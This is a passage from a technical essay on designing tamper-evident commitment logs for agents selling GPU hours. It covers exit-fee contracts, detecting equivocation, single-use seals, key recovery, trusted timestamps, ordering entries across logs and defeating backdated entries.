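Suppose P's contract also lets it leave for $40, and P may find cheaper hours elsewhere. S would now like P to leave first, because S would then collect $40 from P and be free to serve Q without paying to leave. P has the same reason to wait for S.

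Sandholm and Lesser work out how this affects the decision. Let r be the price, f the fee S must pay and p the chance that P leaves. Suppose both must declare at the same time, and each one that leaves pays. Leaving costs S the fee for certain. It gains S something only if P would otherwise have stayed, which has a chance of 1 − p. S therefore does best to leave only if Q's offer is above

r + f / (1 − p)

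If P is sure to stay, the least S will accept is $240, so S takes Q's offer of $260. If P has an even chance of leaving, the least S will accept is $280, so S turns Q down. At a one-in-three chance, S is indifferent to the $260 offer. P and Q can therefore both remain in a contract that each would gladly pay to leave.

If S has to declare before P, waiting is even more attractive. Once S has left, P has no reason to pay to leave, so by leaving first, S gives up the chance of collecting P's fee. With a one-in-three chance that P leaves, S would need an offer above $280 instead of $260.

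An ordinary log encourages this waiting because each party can watch for the other's exit entry until the last moment. To avoid it, S and P could each register a hash of their decision combined with a random number, so that nobody could guess the decision from the hash. Both would reveal their decisions after a deadline.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that exit fees can enable deals that no binding contract could, even though each side may wait for the other to exit first. In their example, a buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere, with every price from 0 to 100 equally likely, and a seller expects to earn 55 elsewhere, with every price from 0 to 110 equally likely. No binding price works, because the buyer won't commit to paying more than 50 and the seller won't commit to accepting less than 55. But both would accept a price of 52.5 if the buyer could exit for a fee of 26.25 and the seller for 30,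 with both declaring at the same time whether they will exit.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave, if it ignored the other's plans, for an offer | below 26.25 | above 82.50 |
| Actually leaves for an offer | below 20.50 | above 90.24 |
| Expected result without a contract | pays 50 | earns 55 |
| Expected result with the contract | pays 44.94 | earns 59.81 |

Each side holds out for a better offer than it would if it ignored the other's plans, and both still come out ahead.

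They also prove that for any binding contract, some levelled contract gives both sides a higher expected payoff if the seller's outside offers have a ceiling and there is some chance that the buyer will find a price below what the seller could expect to earn elsewhere. The same holds with the roles reversed. The proof sets the seller's fee so high that the seller never leaves, and sets the buyer's fee equal to what the seller can expect to lose if the buyer leaves. The buyer then leaves only when it saves more than the seller loses, and a slightly higher contract price shares the gain between them.

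By the same reasoning, the best fee for S would have been $30, the amount P would lose. With a $40 fee, S would turn down an offer of $235 from Q, even though accepting it would leave S and P $5 better off in total.

Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, show that different rules about who declares first produce the same expected total once the parties choose the best price and fees for each rule. This no longer holds if the agents aren't risk neutral, meaning that they care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. For example, a small firm that one cancelled order could bankrupt should ask for a higher fee than these calculations suggest.

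### How a log shows which version is current

RFC 9943 (Birkholz et al.), the standard for transparency logs, gives each signed statement an issuer and a subject, and readers use the subject to group statements about the same thing. It recommends that an issuer who learns of a change register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The new statement may supersede the old one, but the RFC defines no field for a version number or a predecessor and leaves those details to applications.

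That isn't enough for a commitment log. If S registers "80 hours" and later "40 hours", both under the subject "order 17", a reader can't tell whether S owes P 40 hours or 120. The reader also can't assume that S wrote the two statements in the order the log lists them, unless the log's policy guarantees this.

The standard also gives each statement only one issuer, but a renegotiation needs two signatures. P could register a matching statement under the same subject, but until it did, the log would contain a change that only one party had signed. Putting both signatures in the content of a single statement is simpler. The standard allows a log to require extra header fields, so an operator could require a version number and a predecessor hash without having to read the price.

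These two fields turn the history of an order into a chain.

| Version | Predecessor | Hours for P | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80 | A |
| 2 | A | 40 | B |
| 3 | B | 50 | C |

A reader follows the chain to its last entry and finds that S owes 50 hours. If somebody withholds version 2, the version numbers show a gap. The hashes prevent S from substituting a different version 1, because the substitute's hash would not be A.

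The arithmetic does not prevent S from signing two entries that both name A as their predecessor. Suppose S and P agree on a version 2 that raises the order to 90 hours. S then signs another version 2 that cuts the order to 40 hours, and shows that one to Q.

| | The version 2 that P holds | The version 2 that Q sees |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | A | A |
| Hours for P | 90 | 40 |
| Hours apparently left out of S's 100 | 10 | 60 |

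Q buys 60 hours and believes that S can supply them, but S owes 150 in total. Each chain looks sound on its own. Anyone who compares the two chains can prove from S's signatures, without knowing S's capacity, that S gave two different accounts of the same order.

Q can protect itself by refusing any version that lacks P's signature. S would then need P's help or an old draft that P had signed. Q can also demand a receipt from the log, but RFC 9943 allows many logs to operate side by side, so S could register the 90-hour version in one and the 40-hour version in another. Version 1 should therefore name the only log in which the parties can register its successors.

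Blockchains use the same kind of evidence. In a network such as Cosmos, computers called validators vote on which block of transactions comes next, and a validator that votes for two different blocks in the same round has equivocated. A valid accusation contains two votes of the same type, from the same validator, for different blocks at the same position in the chain and in the same round. Both signatures must be valid, and the validator must have been entitled to vote at the time. Each signature also covers the name of the blockchain, so nobody can combine votes from two networks into a false accusation.

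To show equivocation in a commitment log, two entries should have the same debtor, order and predecessor but different content. Cosmos ignores evidence once it passes a certain age, which its designers say should be shorter than the time a departing validator must wait to get its deposit back. That way, the deposit can still be taken when the evidence arrives. A commitment log that relies on deposits should likewise hold a seller's deposit until buyers have had time to compare versions.

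### Allowing only one successor

Proof of a fork helps Q only if somebody brings the two versions together. It would be better if S could not produce a second successor that anyone would accept. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, calls the tool for this a *single-use seal*, after the numbered seals on shipping containers. His *Scalable single use seal asset transfer* defines a seal as an object that someone can close over a message exactly once. A seal has three operations.

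- Gen(p) creates a seal l that only the holder of key p can close.
- Close(l, m, s) closes the seal over message m with signature s, and produces a proof w, which Todd calls a witness.
- Verify(l, w, m) checks that somebody closed seal l over message m.

The scheme is secure if nobody can make Verify succeed for two different messages and the same seal. If order 17 used this scheme, version 1 would contain a seal. The parties would make version 2 by closing that seal over a message containing the new terms and a fresh seal for version 3. S could still sign both a 90-hour version and a 40-hour version, but could get a valid proof for only one. Todd allows other conditions in place of a single key, so closing the seal could require both S's signature and P's.

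*Single-use-Seal Implementation*, a message on a Bitcoin developers' mailing list, likens a seal to a key that can sign only once, and says that making one takes more than mathematics, such as a trusted party or Bitcoin's proof of work. Todd's simplest version is a trusted notary that creates a separate key for each seal, signs one message with it and destroys it. Another uses a Bitcoin payment, because the network lets the payment's owner spend it only once.

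His third version, which uses a published ledger, is the most similar to a commitment log. In a talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Single use seals*, Todd explains that the first valid signature to appear in the ledger closes the seal, and later ones have no effect. The proof must show that one update of the ledger contains the signature and that no earlier update since the seal's creation does. The ledger stores each update as a tree sorted by key, which keeps proofs of absence short. Todd estimates that with 12 updates a day, each covering about four billion transfers, the proofs for one token would total at most about 13 megabytes a year. Updates two hours apart would be too slow for S to close a deal in minutes, so a commitment log would have to publish more often.

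The operator of such a ledger can't forge a closing, because it lacks the signing key, but it can refuse to publish one or withhold the data that others need to check a seal. If it blocked the change from 80 hours to 40, S would remain bound to the old terms. Todd also warns that it can be hard to prove that a seal is still open, and advises designers not to depend on being able to do so. But Q wants to know whether the seal is open, since an open seal means that P's order hasn't changed. A log that Q can read in full up to the latest checkpoint shows this more directly.

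A seal on order 17 doesn't prevent the original double sale either, because S's promise to Q on Tuesday had its own chain and changed nothing in P's. Todd's scheme for divisible assets could prevent the double sale by putting seals on the hours themselves. Each holding has a seal and an amount, and a transfer is valid only if the new holdings total no more than the old ones.

| Step | P holds | Q holds | S holds |
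|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| S transfers 80 hours to P | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| P returns 40 hours | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| S transfers 60 hours to Q | 40 | 60 | 0 |

After the first sale, S has only 20 hours left to transfer, so it can't give Q 60 unless P first returns some, and only P can close the seal on P's hours. This makes overselling impossible rather than just detectable, provided that the opening figure is right. Todd's scheme assumes that the first holdings are valid, so S could begin by claiming 200 hours. The scheme also rules out sales that the feasibility test would allow, such as a firm promise to Q that S plans to meet by buying hours from T on Thursday.

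### When a later entry may replace an earlier one

If a thief steals S's everyday signing key and uses it to register an exit from order 17 before S registers a successor, a strict rule that the first successor wins would uphold the thief's exit. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) deals with a similar problem in logs that record which keys control an identifier. It defines *duplicity* as the existence of a verified but different version of an event at the same place in such a log. Each copy of the log keeps the first version it receives, under the motto "first seen, always seen, never unseen", and one good copy is enough to expose a conflicting one.

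KERI lets a later event replace an earlier one only to recover from a stolen key. The owner signs ordinary events with the current key and replaces that key through events called rotations. At each rotation, the owner publishes a hash of the next key but doesn't use that key until the next rotation. A thief who steals the current key can therefore sign ordinary events but normally can't rotate.

- An ordinary event can't replace anything.
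- A rotation can replace an ordinary event at the same position, along with everything after it, if no other rotation has come later.
- A rotation can't replace another rotation, except where a second identifier has to approve them. In that case, a new rotation can replace the most recent one if its approval came later.

The replaced events stay in the log on a *disputed* branch, and the recovered history continues as the trunk. Each event has a sequence number for its position and a separate number for the order in which that copy of the log received it, so the log can keep two events at the same position.

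S could use a reserve key in the same way to undo the thief's exit from order 17. Its deal with P would return to the trunk, and the false exit would remain visible. But S could also falsely blame a thief for a genuine exit it regrets, and the reserve key proves only who is signing now. Under KERI, the owner stays responsible for harm that a stolen key causes. A commitment log should go further and let a recovery restore duties but never remove them. S could then use its reserve key to restore the 80 hours it owes P, but not to cancel the 60 hours that Q bought in good faith.

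KERI doesn't prevent S from signing two versions. If P's copy received the 90-hour version first and Q's copy received the 40-hour version first, each would keep the version it had until somebody compared them. Seals give stronger protection but depend on a notary or ledger that everyone uses. For a log with a single named operator and independent witnesses, the simplest arrangement is to accept the first valid successor, refuse later ones but record the attempts, and allow replacement only for recovery.

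### A change that needs its reason attached

Two entries by one agent can conflict without forming a fork. One example is *amnesia*, a fault in Tendermint, the voting procedure that Cosmos blockchains use. As Cosmos' *Fork accountability* explains, a validator that sees more than two-thirds of all first-stage votes go to one block locks onto that block and casts a second-stage vote for it. In later rounds, it may vote for a different block only if it sees the same level of support for that one. A validator that switches without this support commits amnesia, because it has "forgotten" its lock.

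A validator's conflicting votes are enough to prove equivocation if they are in the same round, but not if they are in different rounds, because an honest validator may have had good reason to switch. Tendermint's developers therefore proposed that a validator that changes its vote keep a *proof of lock change*, the other validators' votes that entitled it to switch, for as long as anyone could still accuse it. In another version of the same design document, the short-term plan is only to detect attacks that involve unjustified vote changes, without identifying or punishing the validators behind them.

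Amnesia is too important a fault to ignore. If between one-third and two-thirds of validators are faulty, every attack that makes honest validators disagree involves either amnesia or a double vote, according to formal verification results cited in *Accountability and Incentives for Consensus*, a post on the Starknet blockchain's forum.

S's move from 80 hours to 40 is like a change of vote between rounds. The two entries alone don't show whether S behaved properly, but P's signature on the second justifies the change. Tendermint's proposal has each validator store its own justification, which the validator could lose or discard. A commitment log can avoid this by rejecting any change that doesn't include its justification: P's signature for a renegotiation, proof of payment for an exit under the contract, or the reserve key's signature for a recovery.

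## Proving which entry came first

A revocation, release or new version frees S's hours for another buyer only if it takes effect before the next sale. If S's promise to P ended on the same day S sold to Q, and nobody disputes the amounts, the verdict depends only on the order of two entries that may be a second apart.

When both entries are in one log, their positions normally show which came first. But the operator chooses the positions, S may have signed an entry long before registering it, and the two entries may be in different logs. An auditor who needs more than positions can use clocks or hashes.

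### Getting a token from a time authority

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, defines a way for a third party, called a *time-stamping authority*, to vouch for a time. Suppose S has signed a revocation of its promise to P and wants to prove when it signed.

1. S hashes the signed revocation and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash method. It can add a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
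2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash method and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the revocation itself.
3. The authority reads its clock and puts together a token. This contains the hash, the time, a unique serial number, the policy under which the authority works, and the nonce if S sent one. The token can also state how accurate the time is, and it has an "ordering" field that the authority can set to true.
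4. The authority signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
5. S checks the signature and the hash. It also checks the nonce, or compares the time with its own clock, to make sure that nobody has sent it an old reply.

The authority doesn't check who requests the token, so the token doesn't name S. It shows only that the signed revocation existed by the stated time.

A token's stated accuracy is a margin on either side of the time it gives. Suppose the revocation's token gives 12:00:00, the token for the promise to Q gives 12:00:01, and both are accurate to one second.

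| Token for | Stated time | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the promise to P | 12:00:00 | 11:59:59 | 12:00:01 |
| Promise to Q | 12:00:01 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:02 |

The revocation's token might really date from 0.8 seconds after noon and the promise's from 0.3 seconds after, so nobody can say which came first. The general rule uses the stated times t₁ and t₂ and the accuracies a₁ and a₂. The token with the earlier time t₁ certainly came first only if

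t₂ − t₁ > a₁ + a₂

Here the difference is one second and the sum is two. The difference would have to be more than two seconds to prove the order. The rule also works for tokens from two different authorities.

If the ordering field is true, the rule doesn't apply between tokens from the same authority, because the authority vouches that their stated times give their order, however inaccurate its clock is. In the example, tokens with that field set would show that the revocation came first. An authority that offers this can't give two tokens the same time, so a busy one has to state fractions of a second. S and Q can avoid many disputes by agreeing in advance on one authority that sets the field.

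### Bracketing the moment of signing

A token shows that something existed by a certain time, but not when it was created. Suppose the revocation has a token from 12:00 and the promise to Q has one from 12:10, a gap far larger than any clock error. S might still have signed the promise at 11:50 and waited 20 minutes to have it stamped. To prove that the revocation came first, an auditor needs a latest possible time for the revocation and an earliest possible time for the promise.

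Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, published as the standard RFC 9921 in February 2026, provides for both. It describes two places to put an RFC 3161 timestamp token in COSE, a compact format for signed messages.

| Where the token goes | What the authority stamps | What the token shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the signed part | The finished signature | S signed no later than the token's time |
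| Inside the signed part | The content, before S signs it | S signed no earlier than the token's time |

An outer token proves that S signed before the token was issued, because the authority can't stamp a signature that doesn't exist yet. An inner token proves that S signed after it was issued, because S needed the token to make a signature that covers it. A message with both was therefore signed between the two times. Buldas, Laud and colleagues had earlier proposed the same kind of bracket in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*. In their version, the signer has a random number stamped, puts that stamp in the document, signs, and then has the signature stamped.

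Suppose S does this for both entries.

| Entry | Inner token | Outer token |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the promise to P | 11:40 | 11:42 |
| Promise to Q | 11:45 | 11:47 |

S signed the revocation by 11:42 and didn't sign the promise until 11:45 or later, so the revocation came first. If the promise's inner token were from 11:41 instead, the two brackets would overlap and the order would be unknown.

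RFC 9921 warns against confusing the two tokens. A checker that treats the time in an inner token as the time of signing can accept a signature made after the signer revoked the key. For example, if S revokes a stolen key at noon, the thief can take a text stamped at eleven and sign it at one o'clock. The eleven o'clock token is genuine, but it dates only the text. The same mistake could mislead P if S had the wording of a revocation stamped on Monday, left it unsigned until Wednesday, and pointed to Monday's token. Only a token that covers the signature can show that S had signed by a given time. The RFC's introduction makes the mistake easier because it states, for both kinds of message, that the signer signed "at least at the time specified by the TSA" (the time-stamping authority).

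The difference also affects whether a token is kept in a log, because transparency logs commonly register only the signed part of a statement, which would leave out an outer token. Anyone who handles the message can also remove or replace an outer token without invalidating S's signature. An inner token avoids both problems. The log's registration time can then replace the outer token, since S must have signed an entry before the log accepted it.

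Inner tokens can compromise privacy. The authority sees only a hash, but "80 GPU-hours on Friday" is short and easy to guess, so anyone holding the hash could try likely amounts until one matched. Birkholz and colleagues suggest mixing in a random number that the recipient knows and the authority doesn't, though their standard doesn't specify how.

### Order from hashes

A simple timestamp token requires trust in the authority that issued it. Buldas and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether the authority issued the token at the time shown on it, and that a leak of the authority's key casts doubt on all its old tokens. Linked timestamping reduces the need for this trust by making each stamp depend on those before it.

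The idea comes from Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They compare it to a laboratory notebook with sewn, numbered pages, where a scientist can't slip in an entry later without leaving a trace. Their service numbers the requests it receives. For request n, it signs the certificate

C(n) = (n, t(n), ID(n), y(n), L(n))

where t(n) is the time, ID(n) identifies the client, and y(n) is the hash of the client's document. The last part, L(n), links the certificate to the previous request:

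L(n) = (t(n−1), ID(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

H is a hash function, so L(n) depends on every earlier request. The service can't prepare certificate n in advance, because it doesn't know what the earlier clients will send. It also can't insert a document into the past, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed. The order therefore holds even if every t(n) is wrong. After each request, the service tells the previous client who made it. Anyone who doubts S's certificate can ask the next client for its own certificate, which must contain S's hash.

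A chain without a trusted clock must still be tied to calendar dates. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes how Surety, a company that has used the method since 1995, prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. Every document that went into that hash is therefore at least as old as the newspaper. Alternatively, P could register a random number at noon by its own clock. P would then know that the log accepted every later entry after noon.

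A link between two stamps doesn't prove which document was created first. Buldas and colleagues stress that if stamp n comes before stamp m, document n existed when the service made stamp m, but document m might have existed even earlier. Haber and Stornetta likewise regard a stamp as evidence only that a document has not been backdated, unless stamping is part of creating the document. In that case, the stamp limits both how early and how late the document could have been created. They give the example of a telephone exchange that can't connect a call without data from the previous one.

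A commitment log can meet this exception with a rule that promises and revocations take effect only when registered. Registering is then part of promising and revoking, so the order of entries in the chain is the order of the acts themselves. However, S can still hand Q a signed promise directly, and Q may rely on it before it reaches the log.

Long chains are slow to check. With a million certificates between two entries, the original scheme may require a million steps. Buldas and colleagues add links that act as shortcuts, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Merkle trees give modern logs a similar saving. By a formula in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

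Trees have a weakness that chains don't, because the operator usually collects entries for a while before signing a root. Buldas and colleagues found that in older tree schemes, users have to trust the service entirely for the order of entries within such a batch. Suppose the revocation is entry 811 and the promise to Q is entry 823. If a witness countersigned a checkpoint at noon covering the first 815 entries, the log already held the revocation by then and added the promise afterwards. But if no checkpoint falls between the two entries, the operator could have swapped them before signing.

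Frequent checkpoints shrink this gap. The operator can also close it by giving each submitter a signed receipt that states the entry's position. S would then hold proof of position 811 before the operator had heard from Q, and any later swap would contradict the receipt.

### Quoting a recent checkpoint

Hashes can also show that S didn't sign an entry too early. If S's promise to Q includes the root of the log's latest checkpoint, S must have signed it after that checkpoint existed, because nobody could have predicted the root. Including the root serves the same purpose as including an inner token, but S doesn't need a time authority to get the root.

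Quoting a checkpoint also shows which entry came first more directly than a date would. Suppose the noon checkpoint covers S's revocation, and S quotes that checkpoint in the promise to Q. The promise then can't have been written before the revocation was registered, even if every clock involved was wrong.

Without the quotation, S could sign a promise and give it to Q at 11:30, register the revocation at 11:40, and register the promise at 11:47. The log would show the revocation first, as in a legitimate revision, although Q had been relying on the promise for ten minutes before S revoked the other one. With the quotation, S couldn't have signed the registered promise at 11:30. If S had also given Q an earlier version, Q would hold S's signature on it.

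Quoting a checkpoint proves only that the promise was signed after that checkpoint, so an old one does little to narrow down the signing time. S could sign a promise on Tuesday and quote a checkpoint from the previous month. To prevent this, the log could refuse any promise whose quoted checkpoint is more than, say, ten minutes old. Each signature would then have been made in the ten minutes or so before its registration. An agent that works offline for longer would have to fetch a new checkpoint and sign again.

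### The Agent Record draft

The *Agent Record* draft of August 2026 explains how a reader should check the order of entries more fully than other proposals for agent logs do. The IETF lists it as an individual submission that no working group has adopted, so its presence on the IETF's site is not an endorsement.

Every agent has its own log, in which each event contains the hash of the previous one. Checkpoints are five minutes apart, so if an entry is missing from the noon checkpoint but present at 12:05, it entered the log between those times. Witnesses can't date it more precisely than that. If both of S's entries fall in the same five minutes, proving their order depends on the operator's chain and on any receipts that S and Q hold.

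The draft requires software that checks a record to give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the check found | Use in a dispute over order |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs hold, and a witness whose key the reader already had confirms that the log only grew since its last visit | Order between checkpoints doesn't depend on the operator's word |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs hold under an operator key the reader already had, but there is no such witness | The order is what the operator says it is |
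| Unanchored | All proofs hold, but every key came with the record | None, because anyone could have made up the record and the keys |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness saw a different one | None for the order, but possible evidence of tampering |

The first version of the IETF draft had no "unanchored" verdict. Two outside reviewers then audited the checking software within a day of each other, one by reading it and the other by running it. Each found a case where the software verified a signature with a key taken from the record it was checking. A forger could have created a key, signed a false history with it, and sent both together. The developers later found the same fault in the check of an agent's exported record, in the mode the instructions gave as the default.

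They also found that the software halved tree sizes with an operation that, in some programming languages, keeps only the last 32 bits of a number. A tree of 4,294,967,297 entries is then treated as a tree of one entry, and the check stops before linking the old root to the new tree. A forger who claimed that size could fake both inclusion and consistency proofs with almost no effort. Among the faults involving witnesses, a witness's refusal looked much like a countersignature, so a reader could count a warning as support.

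The revised draft has rules against all of these faults. But by August, nobody outside the project had built a checker from the specification alone, and the developers require this before they will call version 0.1 complete. Such faults can matter more than the strength of the hash function, since a reader who relies on a broken checker will accept entries in any order. In a serious dispute, P and Q should each run a different checker.

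Anyone can tell that a signature came before the revocation of its key if the log or a time authority recorded the signature before the revocation. If the signature turns up only later, with no timestamp from outside the log, nothing in the log shows whether the owner made it before the revocation or a thief made it afterwards. The draft therefore goes too far in stating that anyone can always decide the order because witnesses check every event.

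### Accepted but not yet published

A log can accept an entry before anyone else can see it. In the original Certificate Transparency design by Laurie and colleagues, the log immediately returned a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a *maximum merge delay*. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that this limit was usually 24 hours and that several important logs exceeded it.

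This would be a poor model for a commitment log. S could hold a receipt for its revocation, timestamped ten o'clock on Tuesday, while P still saw the old promise on Wednesday morning. The log could also add entries to the tree out of timestamp order.

*MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a monitor of certificate logs found entries whose timestamps implied that a log had exceeded its permitted delay. A reply describes two neighbouring entries, numbers 58,472,861 and 58,472,862, the second of which had a timestamp earlier than the first by more than that delay. The operator said that it had never sent out receipts for the entries. Ayer answered that the operator's signature on a tree containing those timestamps should be proof enough.

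A commitment log should specify whether position or timestamp decides the order of entries. Position is better because the tree fixes it and it is unique to each entry. The log should also never give an entry an earlier timestamp than the entry before it, so that timestamp order never contradicts position order.

Certificate Transparency has largely moved to a design with much shorter delays. Its newer logs, known as static logs, return a timestamp only after giving the submission a place in the tree, and the timestamp includes that position. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* describes one such system, which adds waiting entries every second. A submitter waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. An agent negotiating for Friday's computing time can easily wait that long.

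| Design | When the submitter gets a receipt | Permitted delay before the entry must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Original Certificate Transparency logs | Immediately | Usually 24 hours |
| Static logs accepted by Chrome | Once the entry has a position | One minute at most |

Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets the one-minute limit. The log has to fix an entry's position before it returns a receipt, but DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that the limit isn't zero because an entry can have a position before everybody can read it, for example because copies take time to spread. In a commitment log, S could therefore have proof of its revocation's position up to a minute before P could see the revocation.

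The older logs are being phased out. Aas announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in November that Chrome stop requiring each certificate to have a timestamp from an older log, and Chrome's current policy no longer requires one. But Chrome still accepts older logs, so the 24-hour delay hasn't disappeared.

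Whatever the time limit, the log's rules must specify whether it applies to signing a checkpoint or publishing it. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, imagines a log with a 24-hour limit that signs a checkpoint after 23 hours and 59 minutes but withholds it until just before the 48th hour. The log would have met both written deadlines, but outsiders would have waited almost twice the limit. Joyce argued that the limit should apply to publication. A witness's countersignature is a simple way to measure this, since the witness can only sign a checkpoint that it has seen.

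### Entries in two different logs

Suppose P registers its release of S in log A, and S registers its promise to Q in log B. Each log has its own numbering, so the positions of entry 811 in one and entry 823 in the other don't show which came first. This problem will be common where every agent has a separate log, as in the *Agent Record* draft.

If each log records its clock's accuracy, an auditor can apply RFC 3161's rule to the registration times. The auditor can tell which entry came first only if the times differ by more than the sum of the two accuracies, so clocks accurate to within two and three seconds require a gap of more than five seconds. But the result depends on both operators' honesty as well as their clocks. Ayer says that cross-checks between certificate logs are hard to build, are not always possible, and produce evidence the accused can dispute.

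Hashes give stronger evidence if one log refers to the other. S could quote a checkpoint of log A in its promise to Q. Each operator could also register the other's latest checkpoint in its own log once a minute.

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The promise, or an entry before it in log B, quotes a checkpoint of A that covers the release | The release came first |
| The release, or an entry before it in log A, quotes a checkpoint of B that covers the promise | The promise came first |
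| No such quotation, but the registration times differ by more than the two accuracies combined | The earlier time came first, if both operators are honest |
| No such quotation, and the times are closer than that | Order unknown |

With an exchange every minute, hashes alone may not show which of two entries came first if they were made less than about a minute apart. More frequent exchanges shorten this interval but require more storage and traffic from both operators. If S wants certainty sooner, it can wait for a checkpoint that covers the release and quote that checkpoint.

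The same entry may also be in several logs, with a different time in each. This is deliberate for certificates. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate lasting up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must have at least two different operators. When Chrome checks whether a log had already been retired, it uses the earliest timestamp. The same rule would favour S too much in the GPU sale, because S could register a revocation in an obscure log at noon and in P's usual log an hour later, then claim the earlier time. The revocation should count from its registration in the log that holds the original promise, because P and Q will look there.

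An even simpler option is to require a seller to register all its promises for one resource, and every change to them, in a single log. If buyers in different markets don't agree on which log to use, the log operators have to exchange checkpoints.

### When the order stays unknown

An auditor who can't establish the order should first run the test in both orders. If S had 200 hours, it could have supplied both buyers, and the test flags nothing in either order. The order of the two original promises often doesn't matter either. If S promised P 80 hours and Q 60 at almost the same moment, it owed 140 hours after both, and the order only determines which entry is flagged.

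If the two runs disagree, the result should be "order undetermined", because an auditor who guessed would sometimes accuse an honest seller of equivocation. Schrock's rule for late revocations also forbids guessing.

But if S always got the benefit of the doubt, it could create doubt on purpose by registering a revocation and a sale in the same second or in two unconnected logs. S signs both entries, so it can easily prevent the doubt by waiting for a checkpoint that covers the revocation and quoting that checkpoint in the promise to Q. The log's rules could therefore require this of any seller that relies on an earlier revocation or release. If S skipped the step, the old promise would count as still in force, and the test would flag the sale. That is fair if S knew the rule beforehand, but the flag would show only that S hadn't proved the order, and the log should record it that way.

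The five-minute notice period suggested earlier for revocations makes close calls rarer, but a sale can still fall near the end of the period. The operator can give that deadline a position in the log by adding an entry when the five minutes are up to record that the revocation is in effect. S's promise to Q then comes either before or after that entry, and S can quote a checkpoint that covers it.

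Buyers need a different solution when the sequence of their acceptances decides who gets the hours. If P and Q each accept S's offer of "80 hours, after earlier orders", and their acceptances appear a second apart in different logs, neither buyer did anything wrong and neither could have waited safely. The terms should include a tie-break, such as dividing the hours in proportion to the orders or giving priority to the acceptance with the lower hash. With a hash rule, each acceptance should include a random number that the buyer fixed before it knew of the other order. Otherwise, a buyer could keep changing its entry until it got a low hash.

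## Backdating and other false dates

An auditor can usually establish the order of S's entries, but each entry may also state its own date. S's signature shows that S wrote the date, not that it is true. A false date helps S if somebody uses it to decide what S owes and to whom. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* defines a document as backdated if a check of the timestamps places it before another document that the timestamping service had stamped first.

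The table lists the false dates that could help S in the GPU sale. R is another buyer, owned by the same company as S.

| What S does | What S hopes to gain | What defeats it | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels P's promise on Wednesday and dates the entry Monday | Tuesday's sale to Q looks like a permitted revision | Tuesday's checkpoint, which doesn't cover the cancellation | The operator could help S if no outsider holds a checkpoint |
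| Promises R 50 hours on Wednesday and dates the entry Sunday | R gets its hours before P and Q | Priority by position in the log | S can register a promise to R early, just in case |
| Shows an offer to P as ending on Tuesday when it ended on Thursday | S can reject P's acceptance on Wednesday | The hash of the original entry, and the need for P's signature on any change | P may have missed a wrong date in the original |
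| Dates Tuesday's promise to Q Thursday | The sale seems to follow the cancellation | Q's receipt from Tuesday | S can hand Q a signed promise and register it later |
| Gets a signed revocation timestamped on Monday and keeps it private | S can produce it on Wednesday if both buyers want their hours | A rule that it counts only from registration | S can still cite it as evidence of good faith |

The backdated cancellation is easy to expose because witnesses countersigned Tuesday's checkpoint before the cancellation existed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a signed and hash-chained log can be completely rewritten and still pass every check if there is no outside checkpoint.

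An early date for R matters only if S can't serve everyone. Suppose S's machines fail, only 80 hours remain, and the log's rules give earlier orders priority. R would get 50 hours and P would get 30 if Sunday's date counted, but P gets all 80 if position in the log decides, because R comes last. S could instead register a real promise to R on Sunday and have R release it if nobody needed the hours. But P could then see R's order before buying, and the test would flag the sale to P because S would owe 130 hours.

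Dating an entry too late is called forward-dating. Linked timestamps normally prevent it, but Decentralized Thoughts notes that this assumes the service can't predict or control the requests that arrive between the real date and the false one. In a quiet log where S and parties working with it make most of the entries, they might be able to predict or control those requests. A witness can prevent this by registering a fresh random number every few minutes.

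### When an entry begins to count

The main defence is a rule about effects. An entry affects people who didn't sign it no earlier than its registration or the end of any notice period. Suppose the entry says that it applies from time d, the log registers it at r, and the notice period is n. It then takes effect at

e = max(d, r + n)

S writes in its cancellation that it applies from Monday night. If the log registers the cancellation at 10:00 on Wednesday, it takes effect at 10:05 under the five-minute notice period suggested earlier. An entry with a future date takes effect on that date. Priority between buyers depends only on position in the log, so the stated date can't improve R's place in the queue.

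The people who signed an entry can still use an earlier date among themselves. If S and P agree on Wednesday to cut the price from $200 to $180 "as of Monday", S owes P a $20 refund and nobody else is affected.

Confirming an oral agreement is another honest reason for a past date. In the earlier case of a release by telephone, S and P can sign an entry on Wednesday that gives the dates of both the Monday call and the signing, and they can calculate any refund between them from Monday. For Q, the release still counts only from Wednesday. P's signature doesn't prove that the call happened on Monday, because S could have paid P on Wednesday to say so. A message sent on Monday, or a telephone company's record, would be better evidence.

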